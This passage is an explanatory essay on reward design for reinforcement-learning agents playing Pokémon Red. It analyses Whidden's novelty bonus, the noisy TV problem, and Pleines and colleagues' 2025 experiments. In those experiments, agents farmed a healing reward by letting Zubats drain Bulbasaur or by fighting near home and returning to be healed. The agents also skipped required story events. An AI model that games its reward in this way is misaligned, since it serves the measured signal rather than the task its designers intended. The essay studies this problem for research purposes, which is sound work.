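As an invented example, suppose the program shrinks the Game Boy's screen to 40 × 36 pixels, or 1,440 in all, and measures the distance between two screens by counting the pixels that differ. The table compares two thresholds, assuming the agent has seen only the screen before the change.

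| What happens | Pixels that change | Reward with a threshold of 50 | Reward with a threshold of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and flowers move | 40 | no | no |
| Water, flowers and two people move | 104 | yes | no |
| Agent takes a step in a cave with a plain floor | 60 | yes | no |
| Agent takes a step in a town | 500 | yes | yes |
| Agent opens a menu | 600 | yes | yes |

The higher threshold stops the agent from earning rewards beside the flowers, but it also removes the reward for a step through the cave. In this example, no threshold can reward the cave step without also rewarding the moving people, or reward walking through town without also rewarding opening a menu.

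Whidden's agent got past the first gym leader and deep into Mt. Moon, a maze of tunnels on the way to the second, but in the video it never reaches the other side. GamesRadar attributes this to the tunnels looking too much alike. The higher threshold may have made the problem worse, since two similar tunnels could count as one place, but Whidden has not published a comparison of thresholds that would show whether it did.

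### The noisy TV problem

Researchers call this kind of trap the noisy TV problem. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual thought experiment, in which an agent exploring a maze in search of novelty finds a television showing random pictures. The agent keeps earning rewards by watching the television, so it stays there and stops exploring.

The problem is much older than Whidden's project. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curiosity rewards, which an agent receives when it fails to predict what it will see next. Normally such an agent learns to predict a place and then moves on, but it can never learn to predict something random.

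*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a three-dimensional maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The paper notes that even an agent with a perfect model of the maze would still be attracted to the television, because the average reward for a random event is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With 30 equally likely channels, for example, the average reward for each channel change is ln 30, or about 3.4.

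Unlike a prediction reward, Whidden's bonus has a limit. The program stores each picture, so 30 pictures from any one spot can earn at most 30 rewards. In the starting town, that limit was apparently too high to stop the agent from watching the flowers instead of exploring.

One way to avoid the trap is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. A neural network learns to infer which button the agent pressed by comparing the screens before and after, and the program measures novelty using only the features this network relies on. Water and flowers move whatever the agent does, so representing them does little to help the network identify the button. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues combined such features with a nearest-neighbour memory similar to Whidden's in *Never Give Up*. Their method might have kept the flowers from counting as novel without a higher threshold, though it requires training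 another network. The approach can still fail with the television in the maze, because the agent affects the picture by changing the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that agents using these features were vulnerable to the television.

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching random pictures, because it never gets better at predicting them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new version of this idea and still describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

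Researchers keep using novelty bonuses despite the trap because they can work extremely well. Willison (2018), in *31st October 2018*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that its curiosity method, random network distillation (RND), was the first to beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge. RND rewards an agent for reaching screens where one network fails to predict the output of a second, fixed network. Curiosity can also produce skills that don't serve a game's goal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, two Pong players trained only on curiosity learned to keep rallies going, although players score only when a rally ends.

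A distraction doesn't always ruin the result, either. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a noisy room to a small grid world. An agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal, and kept doing so even after it had found the goal. The noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

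### Rewarding places instead of pictures

In the second version of his code, released in October 2024, Whidden replaced the screen comparison with a reward for reaching new map coordinates. *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, which he wrote under the name PWhiddy, reports that the new version trains faster, uses less memory and reaches Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon.

Coordinates solve the flower problem completely, because an agent that stands still has the same coordinates whatever moves around it. They also remove the trade-off over the threshold, since each square of a cave counts as new even if it looks like the last one. But Whidden made other changes at the same time, so his results don't show how much the coordinates contributed. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* reports that soon after the video came out, he had already got an agent through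 the cave by changing some rewards and trying a different learning algorithm.

A coordinate bonus still gives no reward for anything the player does without moving, such as fighting, healing or talking to people. When Pleines and colleagues trained their agent with a coordinate bonus and fixed-length episodes, it reached Cerulean City but avoided battles and menus because these took up steps it could use to explore.

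The screen bonus doesn't help with backtracking, either. Early in the game, the player has to collect a parcel in the second town and return it to a professor in the first. Whidden's agent struggled with this, and he eventually started each game after the delivery. A coordinate bonus has the same problem, since the agent has already visited every square on the road back.

Pokémon Red also suits this kind of bonus because its map is fixed and finite. In Minecraft, where the game generates new land as the player travels, an agent could keep earning the bonus by walking in a straight line. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that describing a game at a higher level than pixels may not solve the noisy TV problem, because the agent may find another source of novelty at that level.

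### The Pokémon in storage

The reward for seeing new things gave the agent no reason to fight, and at first it ran from every battle. Whidden therefore added a reward based on the combined levels of the Pokémon in its party, the group of up to six that the player carries.

The agent began to fight and catch Pokémon. It learned an exact route from the first town that let it catch its first wild Pokémon with a single throw. The game's random numbers depend on the player's button presses, so repeating the same presses led to the same successful catch.

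The agent also bought a Magikarp, a fish Pokémon known for being useless in battle, more than 10,000 times during training. A salesman near Mt. Moon sells it at a high price, and it immediately adds five levels to the party's total. The reward counted those levels the same as the levels of a Pokémon that could win battles. The salesman sells only one per game, so the agent couldn't repeat the purchase within a game.

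The more serious problem arose in the Pokémon Centers, where players can heal their party for free and store Pokémon on a computer. While pressing buttons there, the agent put Pokémon into storage, which sharply reduced the party's total level and the reward. Afterwards it avoided Pokémon Centers altogether, so it stopped healing its party. In the video, as HyScaler quotes it, Whidden says that losing its Pokémon "only one time" was enough to cause this.

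One loss could have had that effect if it was much larger than the agent's usual rewards. But the agent was playing 40 games at once and may have made the same mistake in several of them. The published accounts don't include a count of these mistakes.

Unlike the rewards for the bicycle and the soccer robot, Whidden's level reward penalized lost progress. It came close to potential-based shaping, with the party's total level as the potential, so the agent would have regained the lost reward by taking its Pokémon back out of storage. But the agent's policy was far from optimal, and it still pressed many buttons at random.

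For such an agent, avoiding Pokémon Centers can be the right choice. Suppose healing leads to future gains worth 2 levels on average, but in one visit out of five the agent stores a level-12 Pokémon and leaves without it. The average visit is then worth 2 − 12/5 = −0.4 levels. If the agent left the computer alone, it would gain an average of 2 levels per visit. It could learn this with enough practice, but every loss makes it less likely to enter the building, and once it stops going in, it can't discover that healing is safe.

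Removing the penalty would create a different exploit. The agent could store the level-12 Pokémon without losing reward, take it out for a reward of 12, and repeat this for the rest of the game. GamesRadar reports that Whidden changed the reward again to get the agent to heal, but not what he changed. One option is to reward only increases above the party's highest total level so far in that game. The agent would then receive no immediate penalty for storing a Pokémon and no reward for taking it out.

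With that rule, a careless deposit still reduces the agent's reward, but only later. If the party's record is 30 levels and the agent stores a level-12 Pokémon, the total falls to 18, and the next 12 levels it gains by fighting earn no reward. The agent no longer gets one large penalty that could make it avoid the building, but it also gets no immediate sign that leaving its best Pokémon behind was a mistake.

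## Pokémon Red, 2025: farming the reward for healing

Whidden's agent stopped healing its Pokémon after putting some of them into storage at a Pokémon Center. In 2025, he and five other researchers trained a new agent on Pokémon Red and rewarded it directly for healing. Several versions of this agent repeatedly let wild Pokémon hurt their team and collected the reward each time the team recovered.

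### The experiment

Pleines and colleagues used roughly the first fifth of the game. The agent starts just after the parcel delivery, which Whidden had also skipped. It has to cross Viridian Forest, beat the first gym leader, Brock, and get through Mt. Moon to Cerulean City. There it has to beat the second gym leader, Misty, help a character called Bill and defeat a thief. The seven milestones are reaching the forest, the mountain and the city, beating each of the two gym leaders, helping Bill and defeating the thief.

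At each step the agent sees a shrunken grey version of the screen, the two screens before it, and a small map of the tiles around the player that marks the ones already visited. It also receives a list of completed story events and the health and level of each Pokémon in its party. It gets no data on their species or moves beyond what it can make out on the screen. It presses one of seven buttons about every 0.4 seconds of game time.

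The agent learned with PPO, playing 32 games at once for 2,048 steps each before every update. Each episode began with a budget of 10,240 steps, a little over an hour of play at normal speed, and each completed event added 2,048 more. These extensions made the games restart at different times, so some were back at the start while others were in Mt. Moon. If every episode had the same length, all 32 games would restart together, and the agent would train for long stretches on the same part of the game and might forget the rest.

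The researchers trained each version of the agent five times with different random seeds. They tested every run at 25 points during training, with 30 episodes each time, and their results table gives the best of the 25 points. For comparison, they recorded 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

### Four rewards of very different sizes

The agent's total reward is the sum of four parts:

event reward = 2 for each completed event, such as an important trainer battle or a step in a quest

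navigation reward = 0.005 for each map tile not yet visited in the episode

healing reward = 2.5 × the sum, over the party, of (health after − health before) / maximum health, whenever health rises

level reward = 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4), where L is the total level of the party

The level formula gives a running total, and the agent presumably receives the increase in that total. If the agent received the whole total on every step, a party whose levels add up to 22 would earn 11 per step, and the other three rewards would hardly matter.

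| What happens | Reward | Equivalent in new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| The player steps on a new tile | 0.005 | 1 |
| A Pokémon gains a level, party total above 22 | 0.125 | 25 |
| A Pokémon gains a level, party total up to 22 | 0.5 | 100 |
| The player completes an event | 2 | 400 |
| One Pokémon recovers from near zero to full health | almost 2.5 | almost 500 |
| Six Pokémon recover from near zero to full health | almost 15 | almost 3,000 |

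A full recovery by a single Pokémon is therefore worth more than a step in the story. Healing is also the only reward on the list that the agent can earn without limit. An event counts once, a tile counts once per episode, and a Pokémon that has reached level 10 can't reach it again. But health goes down in almost every fight, and Pokémon Centers restore it for free.

### Bulbasaur against Zubat

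The baseline agent started with the water Pokémon Squirtle. In other runs, the researchers gave it the fire Pokémon Charmander or the plant-like Bulbasaur, and with Bulbasaur the agent farmed the healing reward.

The agent usually got as far as Mt. Moon, where it met Zubats, small bat Pokémon. It then used Leech Seed, a move that Bulbasaur learns at level 7, according to *Bulbasaur #001* on the fan site Azure Heights. Bulbapedia's *Seeding* explains that in the first Pokémon games, a seeded Pokémon loses a sixteenth of its maximum health every turn and its opponent gains the same amount. So Bulbasaur recovered a little health each turn, which earned the agent a little reward.

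The Zubat fought back with Leech Life, which kept it alive by restoring half the health it drained, according to Serebii's *Leech Life*. The attack has a base power of only 20 in the early games, according to Bulbapedia's *Leech Life (move)*, so it didn't end the fight quickly. But it is a Bug attack, and Azure Heights' *Bug Attacks* lists both of Bulbasaur's types, Grass and Poison, among those that Bug attacks hurt most. The damage gave Bulbasaur more health to recover, and the battles became nearly endless.

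Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent walked to a Pokémon Center and collected another reward for a large recovery.

As an invented example of what such a trip is worth, suppose Bulbasaur has 40 health points and the Zubat has 32. Each turn, Leech Life takes 4 points from Bulbasaur and gives 2 back to the Zubat, then Leech Seed takes those 2 from the Zubat and gives them to Bulbasaur. As long as Bulbasaur uses only moves that do no damage, the Zubat's health ends each turn unchanged and Bulbasaur loses a net 2 points per turn.

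For each 2-point recovery, the agent earns 2.5 × 2/40 = 0.125, as much as for 25 new tiles. After 18 turns, Bulbasaur is down to 4 points, and the agent has earned 2.25 for healing. The Pokémon Center then restores 36 points, which earns the agent another 2.25. The agent earns 4.5 over the whole trip, more than it would for two story events, even though Bulbasaur ends with the same health it started with.

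The same calculation applies to any trip that starts and ends at full health, because the party must regain as much health as it loses. The healing reward for the trip is 2.5 times the damage taken, measured in full health bars, so a reward intended for recovering ends up rewarding the agent when its party gets hurt without fainting.

Farming can also earn reward about as fast as playing well. If a turn takes 15 steps and the walk to the Pokémon Center and back takes 200, the trip above earns about 0.0096 per step. The human players completed about 50 events and visited about 2,000 tiles in about 16,800 steps, which under these rules would have earned them at most 0.007 per step. Levels and ordinary healing would have added to that, probably bringing it close to the rate for farming. But the Zubat trick is easier to learn than expert play, because an agent can discover it by pressing buttons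 in a single battle.

The growing step budget did little to discourage this. Each event adds 2,048 steps, which an agent farming the reward could also use for healing, but those steps come at the end of an episode that lasts at least 10,240 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, rewards that far away have practically no weight.

### What the farming did to progress

The Bulbasaur agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 times for the baseline and 23 for the human players. Pleines and colleagues don't report how much health each heal restored, but if the average was a tenth of Bulbasaur's maximum, 399 heals would have earned a reward of about 100, the same as completing 50 events. The baseline agent completed 52 events in all.

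With the healing reward, agents that started with Bulbasaur reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City. When the researchers removed only that reward, Bulbasaur agents healed about 9 times per episode and reached Cerulean City in 26% of episodes.

This is better evidence than any published for the boat in CoastRunners or the phantom crafting tables in Minecraft, because it compares the same agent with and without the reward. The number of heals varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 177, but 399 is still far more than 9. None of the five runs with the reward reached the city at the point the researchers selected.

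The exploit explains the drop from 26% to zero, but not the whole gap between Bulbasaur and Squirtle. With Squirtle, the agent reached the city 85% of the time. Bulbasaur seems a poor choice for Mt. Moon even without the exploit. Pleines and colleagues point out that it learns its first damaging grass attack late, at level 15 (Azure Heights lists level 13), and can use it only ten times before it needs to rest.

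### Healing at home

Some agents learned to farm the reward without Leech Seed. The player's mother lives in Pallet Town, where the game starts, and heals the party for free. These agents fought wild Pokémon near the town, went home to be healed and went out to fight again.

Pleines and colleagues found this behaviour in at least one of five runs in each of three experiments. One used Charmander, another let the agent choose its first Pokémon, and the third gave the baseline agent a memory (a GRU, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next). These agents beat Brock in 69%, 79% and 76% of episodes respectively, compared with 99% for the baseline.

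The averages probably combine mostly successful runs with a few complete failures. If four runs beat Brock 99% of the time and the fifth never did, the mean would be 79% and the standard deviation about 40 percentage points. Those are the figures for the agent that chose its own Pokémon, and the other two agents have about the same spread.

Without the healing reward, the Charmander agents beat Brock 94% of the time, and the agents that chose their own Pokémon beat him 97% of the time. Results barely differed between runs. The researchers didn't repeat the test for the agent with memory.

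Agents may also have farmed the healing reward in some runs with Squirtle. In an experiment called Fast, the researchers sped up the game's text and turned off battle animations. Agents visited Pokémon Centers 111 times per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 134, which suggests that they went there constantly in one or two of the five runs. Yet Fast had the highest rate of reaching Cerulean City, 93%, so frequent healing didn't always stop an agent from advancing.

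### What removing the reward cost

Since the healing reward caused all this, the obvious repair is to delete it. The results show what happened when the researchers did so.

| Agent | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Heals | Pokémon Center visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23 | 13 |
| Baseline (Squirtle) | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 | 19 |
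| Baseline, no healing reward | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Baseline, no level reward | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 | 20 |
| Baseline with memory | 3.93 | 76% | 49% | 21% | 23 | 18 |
| Fast | 4.40 | 98% | 93% | 33% | 48 | 111 |
| Fast, no healing reward | 3.77 | 97% | 73% | 12% | 3 | 0.01 |
| Chooses first Pokémon | 3.43 | 79% | 75% | 29% | 34 | 44 |
| Chooses first Pokémon, no healing reward | 3.40 | 97% | 45% | 1% | 6 | 0.01 |
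| Charmander | 3.03 | 69% | 53% | 2% | 26 | 58 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 3.73 | 94% | 88% | 0% | 3 | 0.01 |
| Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 | 88 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 3.18 | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 | 0.01 |

The baseline agent reached Cerulean City slightly more often without the reward, but it beat Misty in only 7% of episodes, compared with 27% with the reward. This difference alone wouldn't prove anything because the five runs vary so much (the standard deviation of the 27% is about 30 percentage points). But Fast and the agent that chose its own Pokémon show the same drop, and no version did better against Misty without the reward.

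The effect on Pokémon Centers is beyond doubt. Every version trained without the healing reward practically stopped going there.

Pleines and colleagues attribute the damage from removing the healing reward to blackouts. When every Pokémon in the party has fainted, the player blacks out and reappears at the last Pokémon Center visited, or at home in Pallet Town if they haven't visited one. The baseline agent blacked out about nine times per episode with the reward and about ten times without it, but without the reward it had to walk back from Pallet Town each time. It then needed about 28,800 steps to reach Cerulean City, compared with 25,300 with the reward and 11,200 for the human players.

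Its strongest Pokémon was also weaker, at level 23 instead of 27 or 28. That may matter more against Misty than the walking does.

The same reward ruined the Bulbasaur runs but helped the Squirtle runs. With Squirtle, it got the agent into the habit of visiting Pokémon Centers, and farming was either less rewarding or harder to find. The researchers could not have predicted from the reward formula which starting Pokémon would lead the agent to farm it.

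### Charging for lost health

A less drastic repair would keep the reward and subtract the same amount when health falls. The formula hardly needs to change, because it already subtracts the health before from the health after. It's one-sided only because the agent receives the result just when health rises. If H is the sum of the party's health fractions before a step, and H′ is the sum after it, the signed version is

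signed healing reward = 2.5 × (H′ − H), whether health rises or falls

In the invented example, ignoring discounting, this removes the profit from the trip:

| Part of the trip | Reward for gains only | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 18 turns against the Zubat | +2.25 | −2.25 |
| Recovery at the Pokémon Center | +2.25 | +2.25 |
| Whole trip | +4.50 | 0 |

Visits to the player's mother would stop producing a net gain in reward for the same reason. With discounting, the healing reward from a trip would be slightly negative overall, because the penalty for losing health comes before the reward for recovering it. Changing the reward to 2.5 × (γH′ − H) would make it potential-based shaping, and the agent would then get exactly as much healing reward from a trip as from standing still at full health for the same time.

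Pleines and colleagues didn't test a signed version, and it might cause its own problems. Every fight would reduce the agent's reward immediately. If Squirtle loses half its health in a wild encounter, the agent loses 1.25, and a new level gives back at most 0.5 plus a little for the health that comes with it. A trained agent would have learned that it can recover the 1.25 at a Pokémon Center, but an agent early in training might learn to run from battles first, much as Whidden's agent learned to stay out of Pokémon Centers.

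Like any potential-based bonus, the discounted version also couldn't make healing worthwhile on its own. The agent's effective horizon is only about 333 steps, so much of the benefit of entering Mt. Moon in good health may come too late to affect its choices, and it might still rarely visit Pokémon Centers.

A designer would also have to decide how to treat blackouts, because the game restores the party's health when the player reappears. If this counts as healing, the agent regains all the reward it lost by fainting. Otherwise, every blackout leaves a lasting penalty, which may well be what the designer wants, but the theorem about potential-based shaping would no longer apply.

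Signed health rewards are already in use for single battles. poke-env, a library for training agents to fight Pokémon battles, calculates a value for the state of the battle, including remaining health, and compares it with the previous state's value. In poke-env's *Reinforcement learning with the OpenAI Gym wrapper*, an example agent gets 1 for health, 2 for a fainted Pokémon and 30 for victory, with equally large negative rewards for the opposite outcomes. The agent can't profit from losing and regaining the same health. But a battle has a clear end and a winner, so the library doesn't have to get an agent to rest between fights, which was the purpose of the reward in Pokémon Red.

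Pleines and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper, from February 2025, that the healing reward should be reconsidered to encourage more strategic use of Pokémon Centers. They dropped that sentence from the March revision and didn't propose a replacement.

### The level reward and its cap

The researchers reduced the level reward past a threshold so that the agent would train its Pokémon and catch new ones without spending the whole episode fighting wild Pokémon in the grass. Each level earns 0.5 up to a party total of 22, and a quarter as much after that. Ten more levels then bring 1.25 instead of 5, which is less than the reward for a single event. Higher levels also take more experience to reach, so grinding becomes slower as well as less rewarding.

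They chose 22 as a reasonable level for fighting Misty. But the formula compares it with the party's combined level, so three level-8 Pokémon already exceed it, though none would be ready for her. Catching a Pokémon also adds all its levels to that total at once. A level-8 Zubat adds 4 to the reward if it raises the total from 12 to 20, and still adds 1 if the total was already above 22.

The level reward seems to have led to larger parties rather than stronger Pokémon. The baseline agent had 3.5 Pokémon on average with the reward and 1.6 without it, but its strongest Pokémon was at about level 27.5 in both cases.

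The researchers didn't train an agent with an uncapped level reward, so it is unknown whether the cap itself prevented grinding. In February, Pleines and colleagues suggested that the Charmander runs exploited levelling as well as healing. In the March version, they mention only heavy healing for Charmander. The strongest Pokémon in those runs had an average level of 23, which doesn't look like the result of much grinding.

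The agent trained without the level reward had the best mean score, 4.60 milestones compared with 4.19 for the baseline. Pleines and colleagues first attributed this to early trainer battles, which they said give enough experience for the agent to run from wild Pokémon without falling behind. In the revision, they suggest that the agent could focus on the event reward instead. It did complete more events, 58 against 52, but no experiment tested either explanation.

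The improvement may not be real. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.7 milestones without the level reward and 0.2 with it, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.33. Chance could easily produce the observed difference of 0.41. Picking the best of 25 test points also favours agents whose results vary more from one test point to the next.

The reported score of 4.60 for the agent without the level reward is also inconsistent with its completion rates. An agent's mean number of milestones should equal the sum of its completion rates for the seven milestones. The baseline's six published rates add up to 3.19, and with 100% for reaching Viridian Forest, the total matches the reported 4.19. For the agent without the level reward, the six rates add up to 3.31, so its mean would be at most 4.31, even if it always reached the forest. Rounding can't account for the gap. At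 4.31, it would rank below Fast, which kept the level reward and scored 4.40.

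## Pokémon Red, 2025: skipping the gym battle and other story events

Each story event in Pokémon Red gives a reward of 2 only once, so an agent can't farm it. But the reward is the same whether or not the game requires the event. Pleines and colleagues found that their agents often skipped a required one, the battle against the second gym leader, Misty.

### The branch at Cerulean City

The story is nearly linear until Cerulean City, where the player has two tasks, beating Misty and helping Bill, who lives outside the city. The player can do them in either order, but only helping Bill opens the road to Vermilion City and the third gym.

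The player needs Misty's badge soon afterwards. A small tree blocks the way to the third gym, and the player needs a move called Cut to remove it. The captain of a ship in Vermilion City gives the player HM01, the item that teaches Cut, but the player can use Cut outside battle only after earning Misty's badge.

*The Pokémon Environment* (Rubinstein et al., 2025), part of a separate project to train an agent on the whole game, charts which story events depend on which others. In the chart, the six remaining gym leaders all come after Misty. A player who skips her can still board the ship and collect HM01, but then has to go back to beat her.

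### How many agents passed her by

No version of the agent beat Misty in more than a third of episodes. The results for the other tasks in the city help show how often this was because the agent skipped the battle.

| Agent | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Helped Bill | Beat the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85% | 27% | 11% | 0% |
| Baseline with memory | 49% | 21% | 48% | 21% |
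| Baseline, no level reward | 79% | 31% | 32% | 3% |
| Fast | 93% | 33% | 19% | 0% |
| Charmander | 53% | 2% | 17% | 2% |

Pleines and colleagues write that the agent frequently skips Misty while progressing to Vermilion City. The agent with memory fits this description best. It helped Bill in 48% of episodes and beat Misty in 21%, so it helped Bill without beating Misty in at least 27%. For the Charmander agents, the same subtraction gives at least 15% of episodes.

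In at least 58% of episodes, the baseline agent reached Cerulean City but didn't beat Misty, and it helped Bill in only 11%. It also never beat the thief, who comes between Bill and the ship in Rubinstein's chart. So most of what looks like skipping here is probably the agent getting stuck there.

The agent had plenty of time. It completed 52 events on average, and each completed event extended the episode. Even if a dozen of those were already complete at the start, its step limit would have grown to about 90,000, and it typically reached Cerulean City after about 25,000 steps. The published results don't include a count of its attempts to beat Misty, so it may have lost to her repeatedly or hardly ever entered her gym.

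Bill's quest requires the player to do three things in his house in the right order, and leaving early resets them. Agents in the Fast experiment entered the house in 71% of episodes but finished the quest in only 19%. The agent with memory finished it in nearly every episode in which it reached the city. Its results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that the other agents failed because they lost track of the sequence, not because the reward was too small.

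### The same reward for a potion and a badge

The agent earns a reward of 2 for getting a potion from a character, an optional event that takes a short conversation. It earns the same reward for winning Misty's badge, which takes a hard battle against water Pokémon. If its whole party faints in that battle, the agent has to walk back and start again.

As an invented example, suppose the conversation takes 30 steps and always works, while challenging Misty takes 300 steps and succeeds with probability p. With the discount factor γ = 0.997 that the researchers used, the two are worth

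potion: 2 × 0.997³⁰ ≈ 1.83

Misty: p × 2 × 0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81p

Even a guaranteed win over Misty earns less than half as much reward as the potion. The agent can do both, so it also matters what else it could do with the 300 steps. If it explored instead and found a new tile on every other step, it would earn about 0.49. Challenging Misty is then the better choice only if the agent wins more than about 61% of the time, and an agent that avoids her never gets the practice it would need to win that often.

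The route to Bill's house also crosses a bridge lined with trainers who are easier to beat than Misty. Each trainer battle earns a reward of 2 too. An agent that heads for Bill can therefore collect several event rewards on the way, which probably makes that route more attractive.

The later rewards that Misty's badge unlocks hardly affect the choice of whether to fight her. With discounting, a reward 3,000 steps away keeps only about 0.012% of its value, so a later badge worth 2 would add 0.00024 to the value of beating Misty now, about a twentieth of the reward for one new tile. A longer horizon would not have been enough by itself, because the agents never got past the tree and so never saw any reward that depended on her badge.

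Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need stronger feedback. If Misty's badge earned 10 in the example, challenging her would be worthwhile with a 12% chance of winning. They didn't test this. Someone who knows the game would also have to mark the critical events, and the researchers would have to check that agents didn't neglect something else as a result.

### Why the agent chose Charmander

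In one experiment, the agent began in the laboratory where the player picks a first Pokémon. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, whose rock Pokémon are weak to water. But the agent consistently picked Charmander because it was nearest. Squirtle takes one more action to reach, and Bulbasaur takes two more.

Picking any of the three starter Pokémon immediately earns 2 for the event and 2.5 under the level reward, since the Pokémon is at level 5, for a total of 4.5. Waiting one more step for Squirtle reduces that by 0.3%, or 0.0135. Beating Brock also earns 2, but it takes more than 3,000 steps, so it is worth at most 0.00024 when the agent chooses its starter. Even if Squirtle guaranteed a win and Charmander guaranteed a loss, saving one step would be worth about 55 times as much as beating Brock.

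The real difference between the two Pokémon is much smaller. In the runs without the healing reward, which rule out farming it, Squirtle agents beat Brock in 99% of episodes and Charmander agents in 94%. Looking only at the reward for beating Brock, and assuming that it comes after 3,000 steps, the choice depends on the discount factor as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Cost of one step's delay | Value of a 5-point better chance against Brock |
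|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.0135 | 0.00001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |
| 0.9995 | 0.0023 | 0.022 |

With γ = 0.999 the two nearly balance, and with γ = 0.9995 Squirtle is clearly better. An agent might still settle on Charmander, because an untrained agent pressing buttons at random is likely to reach the nearest Pokémon first. Pleines and colleagues don't report what the agent chose at other discount factors.

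They propose hierarchical training, in which the agent picks from high-level actions that each consist of many button presses. If choosing a Pokémon were one such action, the extra step to Squirtle would no longer count against choosing it. But they note that learning useful high-level actions from scratch is hard.

The experiment casts some doubt on the idea that the Charmander agents beat Misty in 2% of episodes because fire Pokémon take double damage from water attacks. The agents that chose Charmander for themselves had the same disadvantage, yet they beat her in 29% of episodes. However, with only five runs of each kind and large differences between runs, one or two lucky runs could account for much of this gap.

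These agents also had to deliver the parcel before the road north would open. Whidden's agent struggled with this errand, and most of the 2025 experiments skipped it. The agents beat Brock in 79% of episodes, and in 97% without the healing reward, so they must have made the delivery at least that often. The event reward was evidently enough to get them through an errand they couldn't avoid, though they did have a choice at Cerulean City.

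### How much to pay for exploring

The navigation reward of 0.005 per new tile is small, but the agents needed it. Pleines and colleagues tried removing it and multiplying it by ten.

| Reward per new tile | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Tiles visited | Level of strongest Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 35 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 4.19 | 99% | 4,275 | 27.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 4% | 3,284 | 9 |

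Without the reward, the agent stayed near its starting point and reached none of the milestones. The other three rewards were still available, but the nearest new event was apparently too far away for an untrained agent to reach by chance.

With ten times the exploration reward, the agent explored almost exclusively and avoided even battles and menus. If walking uncovers a new tile every other step, it earns 0.025 per step at this weight. Ignoring discounting, an event worth 2 then earns more reward than walking only if it takes fewer than 80 steps, compared with 800 at the normal weight. Battles involve a lot of text, and even a short dialogue takes at least ten steps, so a battle with a difficult trainer can easily take more than 80.

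The agent with the larger exploration reward visited fewer tiles than the baseline. The player must beat Brock to reach most of the map, so an agent that skips the battle soon runs out of new places to go. The agent with the larger reward also completed fewer events and therefore got fewer extra steps. Human players visited only about 2,000 tiles while completing all seven milestones, so a high tile count isn't a sign of good play.

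The agent trained with fixed-length episodes also avoided battles to save steps for exploring, though it still reached Cerulean City. It was probably deterred more by how long a battle delayed the next new tile than by the step limit, because discounting makes the last steps of a long episode almost worthless.

### The tree in Vermilion City

The tree in front of the third gym would have stopped even an agent that had beaten Misty and helped Bill. To get past it, the agent must have a Pokémon that can learn Cut, get HM01, teach the move through the menus, and use it while facing the tree. None of the four rewards is given directly for teaching or using Cut.

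An agent is very unlikely to teach the move by accident. If doing so took ten correct button presses in a row, for example, an agent choosing at random among its seven buttons would succeed about once in 280 million tries. A trained agent doesn't press buttons at random, but it has no reason to have practised this sequence.

Pleines and colleagues conclude that the agent needs another reward to get past the tree. They warn that the game has many such obstacles and that each refinement of the reward could introduce a new exploit.

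### An agent for the whole game

Rubinstein, who also worked on that paper, and his colleagues went much further, aiming to train an agent to finish the game, which takes an average person about 25 hours the first time. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, they also used PPO, with a network of about 5 million parameters and a memory of at most about 1,000 steps.

The agent starts with Bulbasaur or Charmander because both can learn Cut. Squirtle can't, so an agent that picks it has to catch another Pokémon to cut down the tree. Squirtle is the better choice in the Brock experiment, but that experiment was too short to show Charmander's later advantage.

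The agent sees a list of the events it has completed, taken from the game's memory. *Observations* explains that the game counts any trainer battle as an event, and even buying a museum ticket. The researchers added four that were missing from the game's own list:

- defeating the rival for the third time
- receiving Lapras, a Pokémon that can carry the player across water
- giving a drink to a guard in Saffron City
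- defeating a member of Team Rocket, the game's criminal gang, in the Celadon City Game Corner

They also rewarded the agent according to map ID, the number the game gives to each building, cave or stretch of road. These rewards can direct the agent to a place before it has any other reason to go there. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the researchers call them "our least favorite addition overall", but say they don't know how to remove the rewards because the agent can't understand the game's text.

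In one story event, the player must give a drink to a guard who says he is thirsty. A person who reads this will look for a drink, which vending machines sell at the top of a department store in another city. An agent that can't read has no way to connect the guard's thirst to the vending machines, so someone who knows the answer has to build it into the reward.

The researchers required that the agent's inputs contain no knowledge a human player wouldn't have, but the map rewards supply some of that knowledge during training. The researchers say they would like to remove many of their rewards based on knowledge of the game, but don't think they can without slowing training.

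The program also records the tiles, maps, people and signs the agent has encountered, and periodically clears these records while the game continues. The researchers call the stretches between these resets mini-episodes. If exploring earns a reward again after each reset, the agent has a reason to walk back through familiar places, which it would need to do after skipping Misty. The resets could also let an agent collect the same exploration rewards repeatedly, like the boat with its returning targets, though the researchers don't report this happening.

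### One win moves every game forward

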